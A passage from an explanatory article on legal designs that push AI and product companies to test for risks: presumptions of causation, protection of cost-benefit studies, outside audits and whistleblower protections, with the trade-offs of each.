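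Wagner proposed that courts presume an inadequately tested product caused a victim's illness if the victim had been exposed to it and it could plausibly have caused the harm. The manufacturer could try to prove otherwise. Basic testing would restore the ordinary rules, and comprehensive testing that found little risk would give the manufacturer immunity. She estimated that a basic laboratory test would cost $2,000 to $4,000 per chemical, or more than $100 million for all untested chemicals, and that comprehensive testing could cost up to 100,000 times as much per chemical.

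For AI companies, a presumption would remove much of the advantage of having no test results. The European rule that penalises developers for withholding evidence is less effective here, because a company can't hand over tests it never ran. But under a presumption, some companies would pay for illnesses their products did not cause, and Wagner accepts that a few might go bankrupt. She suggests a grace period of five to ten years and perhaps a cap on damages. Immunity is a poor fit for chatbots because a developer may change the model a few weeks after testing it.

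Viscusi prefers to protect the analysis. If a company used the government's methods and value of life, and found that a safety feature cost more than it was worth, the company could show the study to jurors but the injured person could not introduce it. The company would lose this protection if the study favoured the feature and it left the feature out anyway. The rule would encourage companies to think openly about risk, but injured people would lose evidence. The study's result would also depend heavily on the company's own estimates of how often its product hurts someone, which raises O'Connor's concern about biased studies. Some harms, such as a teenager's dependence on a chatbot, also have no agreed monetary value.

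With outside audits, the company no longer decides whether to look for problems. The auditor's findings also put it on notice, so it can't claim ignorance. The recent trials revealed how much platforms track risks, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy group, argues that regulators and researchers therefore need access to platforms' data and testing. Audits require fees and staff time, and can expose trade secrets or users' private conversations. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays may also be slow to report bad news.

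Whistleblower protection costs much less. California's SB 53 already protects some employees who report catastrophic risks from AI, though the diet coach's tester would not qualify. But leaks can be misleading, and a company that fears them may let fewer employees see its research, as Meta reportedly did after Haugen leaked internal documents. Whistleblowers also can't reveal problems that nobody inside the company has found.
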